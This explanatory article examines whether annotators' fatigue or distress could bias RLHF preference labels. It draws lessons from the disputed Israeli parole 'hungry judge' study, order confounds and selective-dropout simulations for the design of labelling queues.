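# Annotator-state bias in AI training data and the lessons of the decision-fatigue debate

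## What does it mean to say that annotators' state biases AI training data?

Companies that build AI systems pay annotators (some papers call them raters) to label data and compare the systems' outputs. The annotators' choices help determine how warm a chatbot sounds, how long its answers are, and when it declines to answer. Some annotators work under time pressure or on disturbing material, and some researchers suspect that the strain affects their labels. *Annotator state* means a temporary condition during the work, such as fatigue, low mood or distress, as opposed to lasting traits or beliefs. If such a state pushes labels in a consistent direction, the result is *annotator-state bias*. Random errors, by contrast, have no consistent direction, so they largely cancel out once there are enough labels.

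### From a label to a trained model

The training method at issue is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes two responses to a prompt, such as a user's message about a bad week at work. An annotator reads both and picks the better one. The record of that choice is a *preference label*.

Developers collect many of these labels and use them to train a second model, the *reward model*, which can score any response. Training adjusts the scores until the responses that annotators picked tend to outscore those they passed over. A wide gap between two responses' scores means the model confidently predicts that annotators would choose the higher-scoring one.

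Developers then use the reward model to train the language model. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Annotators don't read each new response, so any regularity the reward model has learned from their labels, good or bad, also affects responses that no annotator judged.

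Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* that developers assume each annotator has a preference between the two responses, that the task captures it, and that combining many labels recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. An annotator whose choice reflects a bad afternoon has not supplied the preference developers wanted, and combining labels does not fix this if the other annotators were affected in the same way. Some training now relies on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and needs fewer human judgments. But as Ghafouri and colleagues note, developers still need human preferences wherever people disagree about what a good answer is, and that includes much of what a chatbot says to someone in distress.

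### The annotator-state hypothesis

In 2026 two researchers turned the general worry into a specific hypothesis about strain. They proposed that sustained stress or distress shifts what annotators prefer, and that many annotators shift the same way because they work under the same conditions, so averaging their labels does not remove the shift.

A *state shift* is a change in an annotator's preferences caused by strain. A *state confound* is the resulting distortion in the recorded labels, which reflect the annotator's condition as well as their judgment of the responses. *Correlated bias* occurs when annotators who share conditions also share the shift, which skews their labels in the same direction.

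An invented example shows why the third step matters. Suppose rested annotators choose a warm reply over a brisk one half the time. Careless errors go in both directions, so the warm reply still gets about 50% of the choices in a large sample. Now suppose half of the labels come from people who have spent weeks on distressing material, and those people choose the warm reply 60% of the time. The overall rate is then 55%. Collecting another million labels under the same conditions would measure that rate more precisely but would not bring it back to 50%.

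The hypothesis includes a guess that strained annotators come to favour replies that acknowledge a user's feelings at once, validate them without conditions and hold off on advice. The strain might carry over from other work, such as sorting abusive text for a safety filter, or it might come from the preference task itself, when the prompts concern self-harm, abuse or violence.

The two researchers offer all this as a hypothesis. They give equations for how a shift could pass into a model and propose an audit of model outputs, but they don't report any measurements of annotators' states or draw conclusions about how any deployed model came to behave as it does.

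### Why strain is a reasonable suspect

The hypothesis matters because much annotation work is uncomfortable. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported on the outsourced workers in Kenya who helped make ChatGPT less toxic. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, found that Kenyan workers were still underpaid for AI training and moderation, and were now organising through a Data Labelers Association.

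Data workers in the United States have made similar complaints. Alphabet Workers Union (2025) and TechEquity surveyed 160 of them and interviewed 15. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports that more than half of the workers who had an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Some 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% of respondents received pay for that time. Unions have a stake in these findings, but the complaint about time limits is specific and bears directly on the quality of labels.

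The best clinical evidence comes from content moderators, who decide whether posts should stay on a platform. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. Of these, 24.4% scored in the moderate-to-severe range for psychological distress. Moderators who encountered distressing content daily scored about 4.5 points higher, on a 40-point scale, than those who encountered it weekly or monthly. An earlier anonymous online survey found a moderate-to-severe share of 34.6%. Spence and DeMarco note that badly affected people may have been more likely to answer such a survey, which is one reason to prefer a sample that covers most of a known workforce.

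Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, used fuller measures. Among 166 moderators working for international contractors, 48.5% passed the questionnaire cut-off for probable depression and 25.9% the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The researchers also interviewed 19 moderators in the Seattle area and compared them with 26 people who labelled data or did technical support. The moderators had more severe PTSD symptoms and more current mood disorders. The researchers did not assess anyone before they took the job, so the two groups may have differed from the start, and they say that the study does not establish a cause.

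The study put data labellers in the comparison group because their jobs, by definition, carried no expectation of disturbing content. An annotator who compares two answers about tax law may have far more in common with them than with a moderator who screens images of child abuse. But some annotators do work that resembles moderation. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) describes crowdworkers, who take on small paid tasks online, as increasingly doing the same high-risk labelling as moderators, with less support and often little or no warning. *When Testing AI Tests Us* also compares moderators with red-teamers, whose job is to provoke a model into producing harmful material and then document the output.

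Shared employers make it more plausible that strain would affect many annotators at once. Large AI companies hire many of their annotators through a limited number of outside vendors and platforms, and people on the same contract tend to share schedules, rules and kinds of content. The Nation (2025) described workers at one such vendor, GlobalLogic, whose assignments supported Google's Gemini, and noted that the Kenyan contractors who had labelled abusive text for OpenAI also rated content for Meta. When a firm like GlobalLogic changes a quota, the change affects everyone on the project in the same week.

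This bias may also have gone unnoticed because developers commonly check a reward model against labels held out of its training. If the same strained annotators produced both sets of labels, both would contain the same bias. A reward model that had learned the bias would therefore predict the held-out labels better and pass the check.

Strain is well documented among people who do moderation and safety labelling, but direct evidence from those who compare chatbot responses to produce preference labels is limited. Public sources rarely disclose whether the same people do both jobs, how vendors move them between tasks or what they saw beforehand. The researchers who proposed the hypothesis acknowledge these gaps, and the effect of strain on preference labels remains a conjecture.

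### Four claims that need different evidence

"Annotator state biases AI" runs together four claims, and a study can support one of them while leaving the rest untouched.

1. **Labels vary with time.** The same annotator treats the same or comparable items differently on different occasions.
2. **State causes the variation.** Fatigue, mood or distress is responsible, and not a change in the items, the instructions or the annotator's understanding of the task.
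3. **The variation has a direction.** Labels lean consistently one way instead of scattering.
4. **The shift changes the trained model.** It survives the reward model and later training, and shows up in what the model writes.

That labels vary with time is the easiest claim to support. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) already lists annotator drift, meaning labels that change over time, among the common sources of error in preference data, and suggests calibration tasks and periodic audits as remedies. Ghafouri and colleagues found striking examples in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot replies from 1 to 100. They picked out 44 cases where one person had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart, with an average gap of 35. One annotator gave a chatbot's routine answer to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. (The researchers went looking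 for large gaps, so the 44 cases illustrate instability without measuring how common it is.)

Yet they explain most of these cases without referring to the annotator's state. They class 25 of the 44 as *non-attitudes*, answers that people give because the task demands one, even though they have no real opinion. For example, people don't have deep feelings about "Hi there! How can I help you today?", whether or not they are tired. A changed label is therefore weak evidence that the annotator's state changed.

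Changes over time can look more like fatigue without establishing it as the cause. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators labeled the sentiment of texts over a series of batches. The average length of runs of the same label grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 at the start to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches, rising steadily for two of the three annotators. Agreement between annotators fell most steeply in the same late batches. Working on autopilot would produce this pattern, but practice would also make people settle on a label more quickly, and a series of similar texts would lengthen the runs even if the annotators hadn't changed.

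A second small case points away from tiredness. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers on language technology, two annotators labelled examples, with "annoying" among the possible labels. The study included 80 hidden repeats, items that an annotator saw again without being told. One annotator kept the same label on 61 of them and the other on 67. The first annotator's changes into and out of "annoying" nearly balanced, at three and four. The second annotator's use of "annoying" rose from 5.6% to 10.0% of the items from 2026 papers, but the rise came in one jump between two batches labelled on different days, whereas tiring over a session should show up within a batch. The second batch also came after the analysis of the first, so something the annotator learned in between is as plausible an explanation as mood.

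The direction of any effect is even harder to establish. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) is the closest to the relevant setting because its annotators compared model responses side by side. Quality fell by 0.08 an hour among five people making an either-or choice, compared with 0.06 among five using a five-point scale. However, an increase in random errors alone could explain a fall in quality. It would count as bias only if the late labels favoured an identifiable kind of response, such as the longer or the warmer one.

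Less consistent annotators can also rate systematically higher or lower than others. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This is a difference between people, though, and showing a state effect would require the same person's ratings to be systematically higher or lower at different times. Demographic, ideological and psychological measures explained little of who was inconsistent, so temporary states could be a cause, but chance is an equally open explanation.

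Changed labels do not establish that the trained model behaves differently. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out or down-weighting unstable labels would improve a reward model. Showing an effect on a model's behaviour would require comparing models whose training differed in the annotators' state and in little else.

### Two older disputes and their vocabulary

Psychologists have already debated two similar claims. *Decision fatigue* is the hypothesis that making many decisions worsens later ones or pushes them towards an easy default. Its best-known evidence is a study of Israeli parole hearings in which favourable rulings became less frequent between meal breaks. *Ego depletion* is the hypothesis that self-control draws on a limited resource that gets used up. Both are fair comparisons for annotator fatigue because researchers inferred a hidden condition from how people's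 behaviour changed after earlier effort, and the explanation appealed to anyone who had ever been tired. They are poor comparisons for distress. *Locating Risk* (2025) lists cognitive fatigue and psychological harm as separate risks of labelling harmful content. Fatigue builds over hours and lifts with rest, whereas distress can last for months and may change what a person wants from a reply as well as how carefully they read it. A failed test of ego depletion is therefore much stronger evidence against claims about tired annotators than against claims about traumatised ones.

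*Preregistration* means publishing a dated record of the hypotheses, the rules for handling data and the planned analysis before seeing the data. For example, a team might commit to comparing the first and last hours of every labelling session and to dropping sessions shorter than two hours. If the comparison shows no difference, the team cannot quietly switch to the third hour and present that as the original plan.

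A *Registered Report* goes further because a journal reviews the plan and accepts the study before anyone knows the results. The journal publishes the paper even if the same team finds no difference between the first and last hour, so null results still reach readers. In a *many-laboratory replication*, many independent teams run the same protocol and pool their data. Twenty laboratories with 100 participants each yield 2,000 participants, so a chance result in one laboratory can't determine the conclusion on its own.

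*Cohen's d* measures the size of an effect by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their average. Gauthier and colleagues report a d of 1.50 for interviewer-rated PTSD severity, which is very large by the usual conventions, partly because scores in the comparison group hardly varied. The moderators averaged 5.61 and the comparison group 0.04 on a scale that runs to 80, and only one of the 19 moderators met the criteria for current PTSD.

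A *Bayes factor* states how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose an annotator near the end of a shift picks the warmer reply in 8 of 10 comparisons. That result is about seven times more probable if the annotator's true rate of picking the warmer reply is 80% than if it is 50%, so the Bayes factor is about 7 in favour of a lean. If the count were 5 out of 10, the Bayes factor would be about 9 in favour of no lean. A Bayes factor can therefore provide evidence that an effect is absent, which a non-significant result on its own does not.

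## What did the Israeli parole study find, and was the order of cases random?

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) reported that judges on two Israeli parole boards granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, almost none by the end, and about 65% again after a meal break. The paper suggested that decision fatigue led judges to refuse requests because refusal was the easy default. That explanation holds only if late cases were no weaker than early ones, which researchers have disputed ever since. Any comparison of an annotator's early and late labels is open to the same doubt.

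### Rulings between meals

The researchers collected 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges had more than 22 years of experience on average. They served on two parole boards that handled about 40% of Israel's parole requests, and each judge sat with a criminologist and a social worker, who gave advice. Of the cases, 78% were requests for parole. The rest were requests for changes such as the removal of a tracking device or a move to another prison.

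A judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each. A late-morning snack and lunch split the day into three sessions. The judge chose when to take these breaks, so the number of cases before the first one ranged from 2 to 28, with an average of about 8.

The researchers counted a ruling as favourable if the judge accepted the request and unfavourable otherwise. Unfavourable rulings therefore included delays, in which the judge put the case off, typically for about a month. Delays made up 48% of unfavourable rulings, or roughly 31% of all rulings. Counting them as refusals fits the researchers' idea of a default, since the prisoner stays in prison in the meantime, but it also means that a good part of the apparent harshness comes from postponed decisions.

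To check whether differences between prisoners explained the fall, the researchers used a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a favourable ruling while holding the others fixed. Their controls were the judge, the severity of the crime, months served, previous imprisonments, whether a rehabilitation programme was available, and the prisoner's sex and ethnicity. Some versions also included the share of favourable rulings so far that day, in case judges had a quota in mind and turned harsh once they had filled it. (The opposite held: judges who had granted more requests earlier in the day were more likely to grant the next one.)

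A case's position still predicted the ruling. In one version of the regression, each further decision in the day lowered the odds of a favourable ruling by 7 or 8%, and cases near the start of a session had an extra advantage. The regression measured that advantage with nine indicators, one for each of the first three cases in each of the three sessions. Eight were positive, and six of those were statistically significant at the 5% level. The largest by far was for the first case after lunch, which had about 18 times the odds of a favourable ruling of an otherwise similar case later in the same session. All eight judges were more likely to favour prisoners at the beginning of a session than at the end.

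Nobody measured how tired the judges were, so the argument for fatigue is indirect. Part of it is that refusing was less work. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2, and the written verdicts averaged about 90 words against 47. Danziger and colleagues also compared the number of cases heard in a session with the minutes elapsed. Each predicted the rulings when used alone, but only the number of cases remained significant when both were in the same model. They took this as a hint that making decisions tires judges more than the passing of time does, but warned that the two measures were hard to separate because they rose together (the correlation was 0.72). Case order could also explain the result. If someone had put the stronger cases first, a case's position could easily predict the ruling better than elapsed time did.

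### Why the researchers thought the order was arbitrary

Danziger and colleagues' conclusion required the order of cases to be effectively random, and they gave several reasons for thinking it was. With rare exceptions, they wrote, the order depended on when each prisoner's attorney arrived. Attorneys waited in a room from which they could not see the hearings and left through a different door, so they could not learn how many prisoners had gone before their client or whether the judge had just eaten. In surveys, neither attorneys nor board members showed any awareness that a case's position affected the ruling.

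Judges learned the details of a case only when the prisoner appeared, so they could not time a meal to come just before a promising case. The type of case a judge had just decided did not significantly affect whether a break followed.

The researchers also plotted four characteristics of the cases against position: the gravity of the offence, previous imprisonments, months served and whether a rehabilitation programme was available. None followed the rise and fall in favourable rulings. Previous imprisonments correlated slightly with position over the whole day but not within sessions, so they could not explain the recovery after each meal.

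Attorneys' arrival times cannot explain when the board heard prisoners who had no attorney, and the regression did not control for whether a prisoner had one.

Jeffrey Rachlinski, who studies judges' decisions at Cornell Law School, questioned the order almost at once. In Scientific American's *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice* (2011), he suspected that the judges had set the order of their cases without the researchers realising it. Levav answered that the secretary of the proceedings had confirmed the order was arbitrary.

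### The letter about lawyers

Later that year Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard published a critical letter, *Overlooked Factors in the Analysis of Parole Decisions*, in the same journal. They re-examined the original data, collected 227 further decisions, and interviewed three attorneys, a parole judge and five staff from the prison service and court administration. From these interviews they concluded that the order of cases was not random. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break and to start on another prison afterwards. Within each session, prisoners without lawyers usually went last.

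About a third of the prisoners in the letter's data had no lawyer. They succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. So the success rate would drop towards the end of each session and recover after the meal, when the next prison's represented prisoners came in, even if the judge felt the same all day. This is an *order confound*, a link between an item's place in the queue and its content that can be mistaken for an effect of fatigue.

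Hearing prisoners with lawyers first could explain only part of the fall. In a session of 12 with eight represented prisoners and four unrepresented, the drop would be largest if all eight went before the other four. The success rate would then fall from 35% to 15%, a drop of 20 percentage points. The original curve fell by about 65 points, from far above 35% to well below 15%. Judges in the original study were somewhat more generous overall (36% of rulings were favourable, against about 28% in the letter's data), but scaling the letter's rates up in proportion gives a fall from 44% to 19%, which is still much too small. Real sessions would show an even smaller drop because their lengths varied, so at the tenth position some boards would still be hearing represented prisoners while others had moved on to the rest.

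Sorting by representation therefore cannot produce the whole pattern alone, and Weinshall-Margel and Shapard did not say that it could. They listed several factors, and suspected among other things that attorneys with more than one client presented the strongest case first. In principle, that could make the decline much steeper. If the first two of the eight represented prisoners had a 65% chance and the other six had 25%, the group's average would still be 35%, but the curve would start at 65%. It would end at 15%, still above the near-zero rate in the study. Nobody has shown that attorneys sorted their clients anywhere near this sharply. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, used a simulation to show that order could also affect rulings in a similar way for other reasons, without any tiredness.

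### What the reply left open

Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso answered the letter in the same journal. They wrote that they had added legal representation to their regression and that the original results held in every analysis. Having a lawyer was always associated with a higher chance of release, though it was not a significant predictor in every model. They also denied that the order of cases depended on which prison the prisoner came from, and said that attorneys with several clients were too rare to affect the results.

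The legal scholar Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, found this reply inconclusive. The researchers had records of the prison of origin for only five of their 50 days. More importantly, they said their results held but did not report whether the effect of position shrank once they took lawyers into account. An effect can lose half its size and remain statistically significant.

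Even a full set of numbers would have left a problem, because a yes-or-no record of whether a prisoner had a lawyer is a crude measure of how strong the case was. For example, judges who never tire might grant 60% of strong requests and 20% of weak ones. If three quarters of the early cases are strong but only a quarter of the late ones are, the success rate will fall from 50% to 30% over the session. If every prisoner has a lawyer, controlling for lawyers won't remove this 20-point fall, and it will look like fatigue.

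Errors in the record cause a similar problem. Suppose this time that only having a lawyer affects the outcome, with the letter's success rates of 35% for prisoners who have one and 15% for those who don't. Lawyers represent 80% of early prisoners and 20% of late ones, so the overall success rate falls from 31% to 19%. Controlling for a perfect record of who had a lawyer would remove this 12-point gap. But suppose a clerk gets one entry in ten wrong. Among prisoners with a lawyer on file, 97% of the early ones really had one, compared with only 69% of the late ones. The early ones therefore succeed 34.5% of the time and the late ones 28.8%, so a gap of 5.7 points, nearly half the original, remains after the control.

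The controls in the original study may have been crude in this way. The severity of the crime and the time served did not reliably predict the rulings, even though Israeli law requires judges to consider the severity of the offence. Perhaps the judges gave severity little weight, or perhaps a seven-step ranking of crime types misses much of what judges notice in a file. If the ranking does miss much, the lack of a trend in these characteristics is weak evidence that early and late cases were equally strong.

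### New rulings from the same setting

Two of the original researchers later published a study with better data. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) examines whether early release makes prisoners less likely to reoffend. The method relied on some prisoners getting parole for arbitrary reasons, such as a lucky place in the queue, so the researchers had to test the order of cases far more thoroughly than anyone had in 2011. They collected new case files from 2005, 2006 and 2008 and analysed 804 rulings on new parole requests.

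Favourable rulings again became rarer as a session went on, but the fall was much smaller, from about 60% to around 30%. With controls, each additional case since the last break lowered the chance of parole by about 1.4 percentage points. Meier and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because the 2011 analysis left out the last 5% of cases in each session. Postponements, which became more common later in sessions, may also have contributed. The 2011 study counted them as refusals, whereas the new analysis left out cases that the judge had postponed for administrative reasons.

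The researchers checked 12 characteristics, and only one, having a lawyer, varied clearly with position. Prisoners among the first three cases of a session were 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer than those who came later, so the 2011 letter was right that represented prisoners tended to go first. Prisoners with a lawyer were also 18 points more likely to get parole, other things being equal. Multiplying the two figures suggests that the difference in representation would account for a gap of roughly 3 points between the first three cases and the rest, which is a small part of the fall.

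Meier and colleagues tried several other ways of removing the influence of lawyers. They reweighted the cases so that early and late prisoners had lawyers equally often, and they analysed the two groups separately. They also adjusted for how many cases each attorney handled and, where they knew it, the prison of origin. The later cases still did worse. These analyses answer the letter much better than the 2011 reply did because they report effect sizes, and they make representation an unlikely explanation for most of the decline.

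It does not show that the order was random. Officials told the researchers that the Prison Service had set the order randomly, with some changes when vans or lawyers arrived late. But early prisoners were 17 points more likely to have a lawyer, with a standard error of 4 points. A random order would produce a gap that large well under once in a thousand tries, and it would still be very unlikely after allowing for the 12 characteristics checked. Some part of the procedure evidently moved prisoners with lawyers forward.

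People close to the hearings have given three different descriptions of how cases were ordered. According to the 2011 study, the board heard cases in the order the attorneys arrived. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's interviewees said the board worked through one prison at a time and heard prisoners without lawyers last. The officials in the 2025 study described a random list. Practice may have differed between boards or years, but the descriptions cannot all be accurate for the same hearings.

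Meier and colleagues also estimated that hidden sorting could explain the whole effect of position only if unmeasured differences between prisoners mattered more than three times as much as the measured ones. This is reassuring if the measured characteristics are a good guide to the unmeasured ones. But the researchers had no direct record of pending indictments or of the experts' opinions on each prisoner's behaviour, both of which judges are legally required to consider. A clerk who put straightforward files at the top of the pile might have been responding to either of these.

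### Random by procedure

The first lesson of the dispute for research on annotators is that comparing early and late items can reveal that someone sorted the queue but cannot establish that nobody did. In 2011 the researchers plotted four characteristics and found nothing worrying, but critics then pointed to a fifth that the researchers had not plotted. Fourteen years later, there were 12 characteristics to check, but the experts' opinions were still not among them. A longer list would have helped, but someone could always have suggested another characteristic.

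Knowing how each item got its place provides much stronger evidence. If software orders the items with a random number generator and logs the order, early and late items will differ only by chance, even in ways nobody thought to measure. Checking a few characteristics is still worthwhile, mainly because it can catch a faulty shuffle or someone who overrode it.

The order of an annotation queue, like that of a parole list, may not be random. A platform might send out short conversations first, or hold back prompts about self-harm until an experienced annotator logs on. Late labels would then differ from early ones even if nobody got tired. A researcher could compare the length and topic of early and late items, but "mental health" describes a conversation about as crudely as "has a lawyer" describes a parole case. That topic could include both a request for tips on sleeping better and a message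 from someone who has just attempted suicide. Unlike the researchers in Israel, annotation platforms can shuffle the queue themselves and record the order.

### The hungry judge in arguments for AI

The parole study became famous long before anyone had resolved these questions. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist and Nobel laureate who had edited the paper for the journal, described it in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow* the year it was published. In October 2021, Chatziathanasiou counted 1,415 citations on Google Scholar. In 2018, the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland cited the study in a Facebook post proposing that Germany put its judges on a diet to end lenient sentencing.

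The "hungry judge" finding was especially popular with people who wanted courts to use AI. Critics of software such as COMPAS, which scores a defendant's risk for judges, worry that it disadvantages some groups. Supporters often reply that human judges are biased too, and that their decisions depend on when they last ate. The economist Jennifer Doleac made this argument in a 2017 essay supporting machine learning in criminal justice. Chatziathanasiou found the same argument in scholarly articles, policy papers and opinion pieces, which often didn't mention the criticisms of the study.

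Chatziathanasiou objects that the story distorts the comparison between judges and software. If judges' parole decisions depend on when they eat, almost any program looks like an improvement, and its own biases may seem a minor concern. Chatziathanasiou argues that if Israeli legislators had handed these decisions to an algorithm because of the study, they would have created new risks without fixing an existing problem.

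Chatziathanasiou goes further and concludes that, on the evidence discussed, there is no hungry judge effect. This conclusion draws on the order of cases, Glöckner's simulation and the complaint that the reported effect is too large to be believable. But a study's failure to rule out other explanations does not show that judges do not tire, and the 2025 data again contain a decline that the effect of lawyers does not explain. The objection to the policy argument does not depend on the stronger claim. Anyone who wants to replace judges because they get tired should first show that they do, and neither set of parole data measures any judge's fatigue.

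## How can favourable decisions decline through a session when nobody is tired?

A study can find a false trend even when cases come in random order. The judge decides when to stop, so the cases heard late in a session can differ from the early ones. Glöckner showed this in 2016 by simulating a judge who never gets tired or hungry and never makes a mistake.

He had been suspicious of the parole effect because it was so large. A fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to a Cohen's d of 1.96, more than twice the usual threshold for a large effect and far above anything found in laboratory studies of mental depletion.

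### A judge who watches the clock

Glöckner generated 10,000 cases in random order. Each had a 36% chance of deserving a favourable ruling, the overall rate in the parole data, and the simulated judge always ruled correctly. Favourable cases took 7.37 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.21, as in the real hearings. The standard deviation was two minutes for both.

The judge hears cases in a fixed order, in sessions of up to 60 minutes. If the next case fits into the remaining time, the judge hears it. Otherwise, the judge takes a break and hears it first in the next session. The judge needs to know only how long a case will take, not how it will end. A real judge might guess the length from the amount of paperwork, the kind of request or the presence of a lawyer.

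Favourable rulings still become much rarer as the session goes on. With 15 minutes left, practically any case fits. With five minutes left, only 12% of favourable cases are short enough, compared with 46% of unfavourable ones. Of every 100 cases that could come next, 36 are favourable and about 4 of those fit, while 64 are unfavourable and about 29 of those fit. The judge therefore hears about 33 of the 100, and only 13% of the cases heard are favourable. Glöckner's averages and standard deviation give these figures for other times:

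| Minutes left | Favourable cases that fit | Unfavourable cases that fit | Favourable share of cases heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| 10 | 91% | 99% | 34% |
| 7 | 43% | 81% | 23% |
| 5 | 12% | 46% | 13% |
| 3 | 1% | 13% | 6% |

The timing of session endings removes favourable cases from late positions, which Glöckner calls *selective dropout*. The effect is strongest at the latest positions. Twelve unfavourable cases of average length would take 62.5 minutes, so a one-hour session that fits twelve cases must include unusually quick ones, few of which are favourable. The effect also appears at earlier positions because some sessions end sooner, but it is weaker there.

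The same rule raises the share of favourable cases at the start of the next session above 36%. With five minutes left, the judge puts off about 32 of the 36 favourable cases and 35 of the 64 unfavourable ones, so 48% of the postponed cases are favourable. The average over all sessions is a little lower, because a case's chance of straddling the 60-minute mark is proportional to its length. Per 100 cases, the favourable ones take up 265 of the 599 minutes, or 44%, which is close to the 45% at which Glöckner's simulated sessions begin. A graph of these rulings would seem to show that a meal had made the judge more generous.

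### Deleting the end of each session

Danziger and colleagues had reported that judges saw no case details in advance, so Glöckner also simulated a judge with no foresight, who keeps starting cases until one runs past the time limit. The decline disappeared because the length of a case no longer affected whether the judge heard it.

Glöckner then added two features of the original study, and a decline reappeared. One was *censoring*, which here means omitting the last 5% of each session, as the 2011 graph did because few sessions reached the highest positions. The other was a slight correlation between consecutive rulings.

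Censoring matters because the judge without foresight stops after the case that crosses the 60-minute mark, and that case has a 44% chance of being favourable instead of the usual 36%. Trimming often removes this case because it is the last of the session. The graph then omits it, just as it would if the judge had refused to start it.

Glöckner set the correlation between consecutive rulings at 0.10. At that level, the next ruling is favourable about 42% of the time after a favourable one and about 32% of the time after an unfavourable one. A run of quick refusals leaves time for more cases, and the next ruling is then slightly more likely to be another refusal. With both features included, the share of favourable rulings fell by roughly 15 percentage points over the session. Glöckner added both features at once, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

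Rulings in the parole data are correlated, which is a problem for the original explanation. Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019), in *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*, reasoned that if granting parole is more tiring than denying it, a judge who has just granted it should be less likely to grant it again. When they pooled the judges in the 2011 data, the results strongly contradicted this prediction. The evidence was more mixed when they let the effect differ between judges, and they did not rule out some broader kind of fatigue.

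### How much of the parole pattern this explains

Glöckner claimed only a partial explanation. The simulated sessions start with about 45% favourable decisions, whereas the real ones started with about 65%. The real judges were also generous at the start of the day, even though a case left over from the previous afternoon was unlikely to come before a different panel the next morning. Glöckner suggests that attorneys may have been present more often for the first case of the day. The real curve also falls fairly smoothly, while the simulated one drops sharply at both ends and is flatter in between.

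Because the real judges probably had little foresight, Glöckner estimated that stopping rules and censoring could account for 15 to 45 points of the fall. Case order, fatigue or both could have contributed to the rest.

Even 45 points may be an overestimate. With a standard deviation of two minutes, favourable and unfavourable cases differ fairly clearly in length, but in the real hearings the standard deviation was about five minutes for both. Glöckner also ran a version with skewed, more varied durations and reported similar conclusions. With those settings, though, 38% of favourable cases and 55% of unfavourable ones would fit into the last five minutes. The favourable share would fall only to 28%, and it could not fall below about 25% however little time remained.

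Meier and colleagues tested the idea on their newer parole data and found little sign that judges' time management was the main cause of the decline. But some of their checks are weaker than they look. If judges put off long cases, cases should get shorter as a session goes on. The estimated change in length was only 0.04 minutes per position, but with a standard error of 0.16, the data are also consistent with a fall of two minutes over ten cases. The decline also remained when the researchers removed the last three cases of each session, but Glöckner had shown that removing late cases can itself produce a decline.

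Meier and colleagues ran a more telling check, comparing cases only with others from the same session. The order of a set of cases does not affect whether they fit into an hour, so in Glöckner's main simulation this comparison would find no decline after the high opening case. The team reports that its estimates became less precise but stayed within the margin of error of its main results. This counts against clock-watching as the main explanation for the newer data. The 2011 data remain harder to judge because confidentiality rules kept the researchers from sharing them with Glöckner.

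### The same problem in a labelling session

Annotation platforms can easily recreate the conditions of the simulation. Suppose annotators compare pairs of chatbot replies in one-hour sessions. Picking the better reply takes about three minutes. Rejecting both takes about eight, because the annotator must then write a better one. Both replies deserve rejection in 30% of the items. The items appear in random order, and annotators apply the same standard throughout.

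Annotators are allowed to skip items, and the platform does not pay for unfinished work. With five minutes left, they look at each new item and skip it if they don't expect to finish. They complete 90% of the items that need only a choice, but 20% of those where they must reject the options and write a new reply. Out of 100 items shown, they complete 63 choices and 6 rejections, so rejections make up 9% of the late labels, down from 30%.

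A researcher who sees only the completed labels might conclude that tired annotators lower their standards. If the platform brings back the 31 skipped items at the start of the next session, 24 (77%) lead to rejections. The annotators then look stricter after a rest, which could seem to confirm the researcher's conclusion. If the skipped items never come back, the training data will contain too few rejections. Longer breaks wouldn't fix that, but paying for unfinished work might.

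Researchers could detect this problem with a log of every item the platform showed, including those that annotators skipped, abandoned or ran out of time on. In this example, the log would show that nearly a third of the late items had no label. If other annotators then labelled those items, researchers would find that most deserved rejection. They could not learn either fact from the completed labels alone.

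Real projects lose items and people along the way. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), legal professionals comparing pieces of work could click "Skip Task" if a task made them uncomfortable, for example because it fell outside their practice area. They could also stop and return whenever they liked. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) had crowdworkers judge statements for misinformation. Of 2,742 workers, 2,065 quit before the end, nearly all of them after the first statement, and only 302 completed the task successfully. Comparing judgments of the first and last statements would therefore mean comparing very different groups of people.

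### Other false trends in labelling queues

**Sorting by difficulty or uncertainty.** In *active learning*, a model helps choose which item people label next, often the one it is least sure about. *An empirical investigation into the inconsistency of sequential active learning* notes that popular methods introduce severe sampling bias and largely ignore it. If the hardest items come first, late labels will be quicker and more uniform, which can look as though the annotators stopped thinking. Late labels will look careless instead if the queue runs from easy to hard. To detect this, researchers need each item's difficulty or uncertainty score from when the platform selected it. They also need some items that the platform placed at random, because the score may miss part of what makes an item hard.

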